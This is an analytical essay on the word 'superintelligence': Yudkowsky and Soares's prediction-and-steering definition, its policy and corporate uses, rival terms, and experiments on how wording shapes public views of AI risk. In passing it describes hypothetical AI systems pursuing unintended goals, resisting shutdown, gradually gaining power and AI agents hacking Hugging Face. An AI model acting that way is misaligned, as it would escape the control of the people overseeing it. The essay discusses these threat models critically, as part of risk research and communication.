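Yudkowsky and Soares separate prediction from steering because there is an objective way to grade predictions. Suppose a program has to predict the colour of the sky, which is blue on eight days in ten and grey on the rest. One obvious way to train it, rewarding it in proportion to the probability it gave to the colour that appeared, encourages it to exaggerate. If it always gives blue 100 per cent, it scores 1 on eight days and 0 on two, an average of 0.8. If it gives the true probabilities, 80 per cent blue and 20 per cent grey, it averages only 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The supplement gives 0.64 because it omits the credit for grey days, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

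Rewarding the logarithm of the probability fixes this. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the best scores in the last column are those closest to zero.

| Probability given to blue | Average score, plain probability | Average score, logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.76 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.72 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.79 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −1.34 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

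The program now gets its best average score by reporting the true frequency. If it reports that blue is certain, a single grey day gives it a score of minus infinity. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the program reports *q*, its average score is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = *p*.

Some other rules, such as subtracting the square of the error, also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total score however the examiner divides up the questions. Suppose the program gives a blue sky 80 per cent and, if the sky is blue, gives dry ground 90 per cent, so that it gives "blue and dry" 72 per cent. If the day is blue and dry, its two separate scores are −0.32 and −0.15, which add up to −0.47, the logarithm of 0.72. Developers use this rule to train language models to predict text.

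Two minds with the same information will tend to agree more as they improve, because there is only one reality to check their predictions against. Any program that gets good at predicting what a webcam pointed at the sky will show will predict blue, grey or darkness, however it works inside.

But the scoring is objective only after somebody has chosen the questions, so the logarithmic rule doesn't restore the single scale that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject.

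### Why good steerers can disagree

Skill at steering toward an outcome doesn't determine which outcome someone steers toward. Two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. If one diner loves pineapple on pizza and another hates it, the same pizza is a success for one and a failure for the other, and an observer can't judge how well either of them steered without knowing what they wanted. Some steering skills are useful whatever the destination, just as a driving instructor can teach people without knowing where they will go.

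Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Under the theorem, roughly, anyone who chooses consistently between gambles acts as if they were maximising the average of some utility function, which gives each outcome a score. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from it that an effective mind does two kinds of work, believing and pursuing, and wastes resources if it mixes them up. They illustrate this with Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides that they were sour. Suppose a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing and the fox refuses. He should either have paid the rabbit or never have jumped, depending on whether he wanted the grapes, and the theorem doesn't determine whether he should want them.

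This matters for AI because more data and computing power will often correct a system's mistaken predictions without any special effort, but they won't correct its goals. Observing the world doesn't show which goals are right, so developers would need a way to score how closely the system's goals match their own. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a simple method that a system couldn't game.

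Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a machine that only predicts would not avoid the problem, because very good prediction requires steering too. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves has to plan experiments, and may realise halfway through building the apparatus that it needs stronger magnets. This argument is convincing for predictions that depend on new discoveries, but less so for a program that forecasts tomorrow's weather from measurements other people have taken.

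### A merit or a smuggled premise

Yudkowsky and Soares's definition already includes part of the risk argument. The word "steering" implies the second step, that the systems pursue outcomes. The third step, that those outcomes needn't be ours, is much easier to accept once the listener sees that skill at steering doesn't determine where one steers. The fourth step, that the systems could prevail over us, again risks becoming circular, since whoever is best at steering the world will get their way in it.

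The book doesn't rely on the definition alone. Its third chapter argues that superintelligent machines would pursue ends, the fourth that nobody would have intended those ends, the fifth that taking the resources people live on would help the machines achieve them, and the sixth that the machines could build their own infrastructure. A reader who rejects the third chapter can say that nobody will ever build a superintelligence in the book's sense. That reader and the authors would then disagree about machines, which is more useful than disagreeing about a word. This is an improvement on Bostrom's definition, which doesn't raise the question of goals.

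People assume the premise without stating it when they apply the definition to an actual system. Stockfish, for example, steers a chess game to checkmate whatever its human opponent does, "short of turning Stockfish off", as the supplement puts it. But turning it off is easy, because Stockfish steers only the board and does nothing to prevent a shutdown. "Steering" covers both a program that is excellent at reaching a goal within its task and one that would also protect that goal from everyone outside the task. GPT-6.2 Astra steered AISI's practice network to the result that AISI had asked for, which makes it the first kind of steerer but doesn't settle whether it is also the second.

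The theorem can't settle this, because a program that always lets people switch it off also fits some utility function, such as one that ranks obedience above everything else. Only evidence about how developers train these systems and how the systems then behave can show which kind they are building.

The definition at least gives a newcomer a sentence in plain English. "A superintelligent AI could outmanoeuvre any government" becomes "An AI that foresees what governments will do better than they foresee what it will do, and uses this to bring about some result, could get that result whatever they tried." This wording makes it natural to ask what result the AI would be after and why, which is the part of the argument that most needs support.

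### How companies and governments use "superintelligence"

Defining "superintelligence" in a book doesn't stop other people from using the word for their own purposes. Meta and Microsoft both use it for something they want customers to look forward to. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", which would know its users well and help them achieve their own goals. That November, Microsoft set up a team to build what its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, calls "humanist superintelligence". He wants it to stay within limits and often to concentrate on one field, such as medical diagnosis. A machine that only diagnoses diseases isn't superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, however well it does so.

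Opponents of the technology use the word too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it, according to the text in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

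Reporters who covered the Statement described superintelligence differently. Bloomberg called it AI "vastly more capable than humans", while The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* described AI that surpasses human intelligence. A machine slightly better than people would meet the second description but not the first.

The US government then stretched the word much further. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound "fake". On 29 September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the full order, which for now gives the new term the meaning "artificial intelligence" already has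 in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises that meaning, which covers any machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, predicts, recommends or decides things that affect a real or virtual environment.

This definition is worded much like "prediction and steering", but it sets no minimum level of skill, so the program that recommends films on a streaming service counts as a superintelligence. It also assumes that humans define the objectives, and Yudkowsky and Soares's main worry is that humans will fail to do this.

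The new usage had reached diplomacy a few days before the order. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". It said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the Chinese government's version of the same passage, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Asked about the difference, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", as NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* reports. The diplomats know they are discussing the same thing, but a member of the public who sees only the American name could easily think the two governments are negotiating about machines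 that surpass humanity.

The same confusion could harm people who want restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and a Texas congressman that would ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Even if the bill defines the term, someone who has learned the official usage and reads only a headline might think that Sanders wants to ban chatbots.

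Outside the US government, the new usage hasn't spread far. cash.ch's *Trump beharrt auf Begriff 'Superintelligenz'*, a Swiss report from October 2026, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still mostly said "AI". Trump's own social network did too, advertising "Truth Search AI" beside his post on the subject. In November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably require a long formal process and could face a free-speech challenge.

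### "Overwhelming Superintelligence" and its rivals

Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, had given up on defending the word "superintelligence" by late 2025. He thought people would want to call a system superintelligent when it was very good at some coding tasks but still struggled to stay focused. Most AI researchers would soon be studying such systems, so he expected endless annoying conversations if safety writers insisted on a stronger meaning. He advises anyone who wants to protect a specific concept to give it a clunky name that nobody will want to use casually. He calls the system he fears most "Overwhelming Superintelligence".

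He means AI that is overwhelmingly more capable than humanity as a whole, not just smarter than any one person. Humanity would have to change enormously to keep up, for example by enhancing people's intelligence. Such a system could out-plan everybody, and it would push any small mismatch between its aims and ours to an extreme.

Arnold worries separately about "Careful Moderate Superintelligence", meaning controlled systems that aren't threatening alone but that people run in huge numbers and give plenty of freedom. They could remain very useful while gradually setting things up to gain more power. Using a single word for both dangers would hide that they need different precautions.

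One reader asked why Arnold was giving up the word "superintelligence" so quickly. Until recently, the reader had never seen it used for being better than most people at some tasks, which would make a pocket calculator superintelligent. Another said that "super" rightly suggests a large margin, since Superman is far stronger than the strongest human, although the prefix can literally mean only "better". A third welcomed finer distinctions but didn't want the vocabulary of serious discussions to change whenever people on social media misused it.

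Arnold answered that writers should avoid jargon that everyone will predictably misunderstand. His example was Yudkowsky's "meta-honesty", which sounds like being honest about when one would lie. Yudkowsky's definition also requires being at least as honest as a highly honest person, which nobody would guess from the name. By the same rule, Yudkowsky and Soares's "intelligence" isn't a very good term either, because nobody would guess that it includes steering.

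A more serious objection is that whether an AI overwhelms people depends on their defences as well as on the AI. The commenter who raised this reserved the phrase "galaxy-brained superintelligence" for systems so clever that controlling them is basically hopeless. The commenter wanted to distinguish these from weaker systems that could build one if they had enough resources, because people can still try to keep those resources from them. Arnold thought the dependence on defences was more a strength of his term than a flaw, because it brings to mind two remedies, avoiding building AI above a certain level and making civilisation harder to overwhelm.

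Another commenter suggested "takeover-capable AI", which names what people fear and doesn't imply a mind of a different order. Individual humans have conquered large parts of the world though they were cleverer than their contemporaries in only limited ways. Often they persuaded one group after another that it would be better off obeying. The term makes "could it take over?" a question people can investigate. But the answer can change without any change to the AI. If banks and power companies fixed the flaws in their software, an AI that could have taken over before might no longer be able to.

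Another proposal was "independence gaining artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that could obtain energy, hardware and whatever else it needs without further help from people. Connected to today's internet, such a system might do intellectual work for money and order circuit boards by post. With only the technology of the 1800s, it might have to mine coal and build a steam engine to power a mechanical computer. How clever it has to be therefore depends on where it starts, and a program that already controls a factory needs much less ingenuity. The proposer liked that "ethical independence gaining AGI" is not a contradiction.

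Independence is a more definite threshold than "human-level", since a computer of the 1950s was far above human level at arithmetic and far below it at chess. But a system could be dangerous without being independent. It could dominate people while still depending on them to repair its machines, as a king depends on farmers for food.

### The terms that policymakers use

In 2023, a writer advising people who talk to governments about AI risk expected the word "superintelligence" to be poorly received because it sounds like science fiction. The usual alternatives differ mainly in the criteria a system must meet to qualify.

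| Term | What decides whether a system counts |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI | whether it is among the most capable systems of its time |
| General-purpose AI | how wide a range of tasks it can do |
| Transformative AI | how much it changes society |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | how it compares with humans in nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Overwhelming Superintelligence | how it compares with humanity as a whole |
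| Takeover-capable AI | its abilities and people's defences |
| Super Intelligence (US order) | whether it is AI |

"Frontier AI" is convenient for regulators because the newest models are the ones they know least about. But a model that could help to make a weapon stops being a frontier model once better ones replace it, even though it is just as dangerous and many more people can probably get hold of it by then. Some writers avoid this problem by defining frontier models as those that might have dangerous capabilities, which changes the meaning of the term.

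"General-purpose AI" sounds much less speculative than "superintelligence", and the European Union uses it in its AI Act. GPT-4 qualified in 2023, so the term alone is little guide to how dangerous a model is. The Act therefore presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is crude, but a company can work out whether its model has crossed it, which it couldn't do with any confidence for a word like "overwhelming".

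Holden Karnofsky, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Ajeya Cotra later made the definition more precise: software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. At 3 per cent annual growth the economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30 per cent it doubles in less than three. Cotra's version is easier to measure, but it would leave out a system that killed everyone, because that system wouldn't increase economic growth. Both versions classify AI by its effects, so either a single system or thousands of narrow ones could qualify. This is useful to an economist, but it doesn't help an inspector decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

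One governance researcher distrusts any term that suggests risk turns from ordinary to catastrophic at a single threshold, and prefers "risks from increasingly advanced AI systems". This is probably the most accurate wording, but nobody could campaign to prohibit "increasingly advanced AI systems", because that would include even an improved spam filter.

A campaign needs a word that people recognise, and "superintelligence" has become one. More than 15,000 people had signed the Statement by the evening it appeared, according to the Future of Life Institute. The word also lets campaigners quote Meta's or Microsoft's plans to build superintelligence and ask how the companies intend to control it. Someone who talks only about "takeover-capable AI" loses that advantage, because no company says it is trying to build that.

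Officials can put "Super Intelligence" in a title and use a narrower term for the substance. On the day of Trump's order, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its promises concern controls and audits for frontier models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The term in the main title is broader and, on its own, would also cover every film recommender.

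A campaigner can do the same by stating the comparison with humans where the word first appears. The Statement's introduction does this. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* paraphrases it as describing systems that could outthink humans at nearly every cognitive task. The comparison takes about ten words and lets readers who know only the official American usage see that the Statement isn't about chatbots.

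## What experiments show about the effect of wording

People who recommend one term over another mostly rely on experience. Krakovna, for example, prefers "capabilities" because her conversations have been clearer with it. An experiment could check this by giving randomly chosen people the same message in different words. Searches found no experiment comparing "superintelligence" with a replacement, but researchers have tested several related changes of wording.

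### Articles with and without human traits

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading anthropomorphic language, which attributes human traits to a machine, changes how people think about AI. They took three published articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, and edited each into an anthropomorphic and a non-anthropomorphic version with the same facts and neutral tone. One version of a language-model article states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other states that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers also used a set of unedited articles that explicitly warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

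The researchers recruited 900 Americans with no background in computer science. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of one kind of text, and then answered more questions. The researchers excluded 85 people who got more than two of nine reading questions wrong. Of the remaining 815, 337 had read about language models, 381 about recommendation systems and 97 about the dangers of AI.

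The table shows results for three topics, each measured on a five-point scale. The second column is the extra change among people who read the humanlike wording, averaged over both technologies.

| Topic | Difference due to wording | Bayes factor for no difference | Change after the warning articles | Bayes factor for a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans losing control of AI | 0.03 | 7.14 | −0.14 | 0.68 |
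| How well testing can make AI safe | −0.03 | 7.96 | −0.32 | 36.87 |
| Whether AI is good for society | 0.03 | 8.21 | −0.40 | 147,324 |

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. The factor of 7.14 for loss of control means the results were about seven times as likely if wording made no difference as if it made some difference. The researchers assumed that any difference would typically be up to half a point. Someone who started at even odds would end up about 88 per cent sure that wording made no difference. Hou and colleagues treat values between a third and 3 as inconclusive. By that standard, when they combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of their 13 measures favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive.

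The questions about loss of control were different before and after the reading. The earlier ones were easy to agree with, such as whether AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones included whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, which doesn't mean that the articles reassured anyone, and only the differences between groups are informative. Agreement fell by an average of about 0.53 points among people who read the neutral articles, but by only 0.14 among those who read the warnings. That gap of about 0.4 points is far larger than the 0.03 due to wording.

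The result for language models alone is less clear. Agreement fell by 0.29 points among people who read the humanlike version and by 0.41 among those who read the mechanical one. The 0.12-point difference is inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.94 in favor of no effect. The published p-value implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.27 points. The warnings made a difference of only about 0.2 points compared with the neutral language-model articles, so humanlike wording might increase worry about losing control of language models by an amount that matters, but the experiment was too small to tell.

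The mechanical wording may also have been harder to follow. Of the 200 people who read each version of the language-model articles, 38 failed the reading test after the mechanical version and 25 after the humanlike one. The difference could be chance, since the two versions of the recommendation articles had almost equal numbers of failures. But it is a reason to test whether new readers understand a replacement for "intelligence" before recommending it.

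The experiment measured only immediate effects in a single sitting, and people who encounter the same wording for years might respond differently. It also didn't vary the word "intelligence". Its neutral articles explained existing products, whereas Slepnev's listener objected to the word while someone was trying to convince him of a danger. The results are evidence against a large, immediate effect of humanlike descriptions in general, but they don't show whether "superintelligence" diverts arguments about risk.

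Two earlier studies also found that wording made little difference overall. Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some of which gave the products human traits. People were no more likely to trust the products described as humanlike, although results varied by product. John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The label didn't significantly change their judgements of particular situations on the road, but people who read "trustworthy" expected the technology to be easier to use and credited it with more goodwill.

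### When the name is almost all people know

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues found larger effects by changing a system's name and saying little else about it. They first posted the work in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. In their first study, 397 people, mostly British, each rated one of ten terms without being told what the system did. The table gives average scores for five of the terms, on a scale from 1 to 5.

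| Term | Humanlike | Controllable | Capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 3.52 | 4.01 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.69 | 3.74 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 3.91 | 4.10 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.93 | 3.85 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.43 | 3.44 |

"Artificial intelligence" scored highest of the ten terms for humanlike qualities, such as having intentions, emotions and a mind of its own. This supports Krakovna's view that "intelligence" makes people think of human traits. But its average rating was below the midpoint of 3, so most people probably didn't believe that an AI has a mind. These ratings may have changed now that so many people talk to chatbots.

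"Computer program" sounded about as capable as "artificial intelligence" and less humanlike, which is what people who want to replace the word "intelligence" are looking for. But it also sounded easier to control, so using it to warn about losing control may undermine the warning.

People also compared the system with a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these comparisons. Langer and colleagues suggest that once people were comparing a machine with a human, they may have stopped caring what kind of machine it was. If so, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence might reduce the effect of the label, because it also compares a machine with humans.

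In the second study, 622 people read a few sentences about a worker called Chris. In one story a system judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers, and in the other it told him which machine part to check. The researchers changed only the name of the system, or replaced it with a human manager. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the performance review was 2.48 for "artificial intelligence", 3.06 for "algorithm", 3.67 for "sophisticated statistical model" and 4.61 for the manager.

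The best term depended on the task. When the system assigned maintenance work, "sophisticated statistical model" got the lowest trust score, 4.60, against 4.94 for "artificial intelligence". Ratings of fairness followed a similar pattern, but answers to seven questions about the justice of the procedure showed no effect of wording. The task mattered more than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was about 2.5 points higher for assigning work than for judging it. Only about 45 people read each version, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

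These results are compatible with those of Hou and colleagues. Someone told only that "an artificial intelligence" reviewed Chris's work has to guess what it is like from the name, while someone who has read eight pages about a system has much better information. Langer and colleagues expected that more detail would weaken the effect of a term. If they are right, wording matters most in headlines, poll questions and the titles of bills, and least in long articles that explain what the system does. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying both the word and the amount of explanation in the same experiment.

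Changing the term may not change people's answers, even in a short question. For a 2019 report, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and asked each whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed, with the term chosen at random. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, a supplement to the report, the choice of term didn't change the answers. But about four in five people agreed that careful management was needed, which left little room for any term to increase support.

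In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned people the term "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and asked which products on a list used it. Most people who got "AI" thought virtual assistants used it, but fewer than half thought Google Search did. This experiment measured what people think each word covers, not whether the word makes a technology seem more dangerous.

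### Defining AI as a computer process

A communicator can also keep the term "AI" and define it mechanically. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people each read one of five such definitions. The simplest defined AI as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data. Another added that AI doesn't have awareness or consciousness as humans do. These two worked best at conveying that AI finds patterns and at reducing people's focus on AI as sentient. Across all five definitions, 21 per cent of participants said their understanding of AI had changed.

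Everyone in the pilot read some definition and answered the same nine questions twice, so part of the improvement could have come from thinking about the questions again. The institute's later surveys of 7,867 adults included people who read no message. But the institute designed those surveys to find out how to talk about bias and regulation, and included no questions about machines taking control.

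That difference matters because a definition that helps with one subject can mislead people about another. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends the pattern-finding definition partly because it counters "myths about consciousness or autonomy". A speaker worried about superintelligence may want to correct the belief that AI must be conscious, but autonomy isn't a myth in 2026, when AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. Someone who is told that AI only finds patterns may find it harder to imagine an AI breaking into a company's network.

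### A gap of 69 years between two questions

AI researchers give very different forecasts depending on the wording of the question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. It asked some when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called "high-level machine intelligence". It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it called "full automation of labor". The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

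An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The forecasts are now three years old, and AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, but the gap between the dates still illustrates how much phrasing can matter.

The survey can't show whether the word "intelligence" caused this gap. Only one of the labels contains it, but the questions also had different definitions and lead-ins. Before forecasting full automation, researchers considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one that they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind physical work and difficult cases that the phrase "every task" doesn't. Some researchers may also have imagined hospitals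 replacing their surgeons, although the question was only about whether machines could do the job.

The same survey contained a smaller example that is closer to the argument about risk. One group of researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, although losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause such a disaster.

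Replacing "superintelligence" with a detailed description makes a claim easier to check, but it can also make the claim seem more likely, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to be true. Listeners who are more worried after hearing the detailed version haven't necessarily understood the risk better.

### Changing the argument

Campaigners have mostly tested which arguments to make, and the results suggest that the choice can matter a good deal. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public. Warnings about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. One explanation the paper offers is that people dislike thinking about extinction. If that is right, a better name for superintelligent AI wouldn't help much.

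Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, changed the evidence in a script between two rounds of testing. The first version used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of how AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, and reported a sizable persuasive effect. The full details of the hack became public between the rounds, so the news may have changed some minds.

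A talk about superintelligence can also persuade newcomers. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then answered objections and questions for about 50 more. Among 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

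The word "superintelligence" evidently didn't stop these newcomers from taking the argument seriously. But they had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so few of them were likely to be as resistant as Slepnev's listener. No second audience heard the same talk in other words, so we can't tell whether different wording would have been more or less persuasive.

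Experts' opinions seem harder to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in AI and randomly gave each of them one of four short readings. The readings included a vivid account of the near future and an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. None changed opinions significantly, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so modest effects would have been hard to detect.

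Field also found that 63 per cent of these experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Of those who knew the term well, 29 per cent thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of those who didn't. Learning the idea may have changed their minds, or people who were already worried may have read more about it. Either way, a speaker who uses the term should explain it, even to AI researchers.

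### The missing experiment

Polls that mention powerful AI don't show which name for it is better. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49 per cent of respondents expected "expert-level" AI within two years, and the same share expected "superhuman" AI within five. People evidently distinguish the two terms, but the terms describe different levels of ability, so the poll doesn't compare two names for the same thing.

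A proper test would give randomly chosen people the same argument that advanced AI could escape human control, changing only the term used for the system. Six versions would cover the main proposed terms.

| Version | What readers see |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a superintelligence", with no definition |
| 2 | "a superintelligence", defined as greatly exceeding humans in nearly all cognitive tasks |
| 3 | "an AI with superhuman capabilities" |
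| 4 | "a really powerful optimisation process" |
| 5 | "a computer system", with no special name |
| 6 | an article on an unrelated subject |

Half the readers of each version should see only a headline and one sentence, and the other half a full page. This would test whether a word matters less when an explanation comes with it. Every full page should list the same abilities, such as writing software and persuading people, so that version 5 differs from the others only in lacking a label. Comparing these versions with the unrelated article would show whether the argument has any effect.

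The researchers should measure four things:

- **What readers say first.** Each reader writes a reply to the argument. People who don't know which version the reader saw then count the replies that dispute whether a machine can really think. This measures how often the word diverts the discussion.
- **What readers expect of the machine.** They rate how likely it is to be conscious, to know right from wrong, and to be good at politics as well as mathematics.
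- **What readers understood.** They write down what would have to be true for the machine to take control. A good version should help them notice if the argument hasn't explained why the machine would pursue anything.
- **What readers conclude.** They estimate the probability that people will lose control of AI, and say whether they support a particular law. The researchers should ask again two weeks later.

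The last measure shouldn't be the only basis for choosing a word, because the most alarming word may also be the most misleading. If "superintelligence" led to more arguments about consciousness than "superhuman capabilities" but the same estimates of risk, Krakovna would be right that the word diverts discussion, but changing it wouldn't make the case more persuasive.

The experiment would need many more people than the ones described above. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about

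readers per version = 15.7 ÷ *d*².

Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small, requires 393 readers per version. Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires 1,570. The smaller difference would still interest a campaigner, because on a yes-or-no question it is roughly the difference between 50 and 55 per cent support. By the same calculation, the language-model comparison by Hou and colleagues, with about 170 readers per version, could reliably detect only differences of 0.3 or more.

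Comparing version 1 with each of the next four makes a false positive more likely than a single comparison would. A stricter significance level of 1.25 per cent for each comparison corrects for this, but raises the number of readers needed to detect a difference of 0.1 to about 2,230 per version. Asking readers for their views beforehand as well would reduce that number. If their answers before and after reading have a correlation of 0.7, the researchers need only 51 per cent as many readers (1 − 0.7²), or about 1,140 per version.

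The written replies have no earlier answers for comparison. It would take about 1,280 readers per version to detect a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share who dispute whether machines can think. So 1,300 per version, or 7,800 altogether, would be enough for both purposes. If the survey took ten minutes and paid $16.50 an hour, paying the participants would cost about $21,000, plus the recruitment company's fees and the cost of the second round of questions.

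Even this experiment would leave out conversation, where a speaker can notice an objection and rephrase the claim. To study that, researchers could have trained speakers make the argument to volunteers in online chats, using a randomly chosen term in each chat. They could then count the messages exchanged before the two start discussing what the machine would do.
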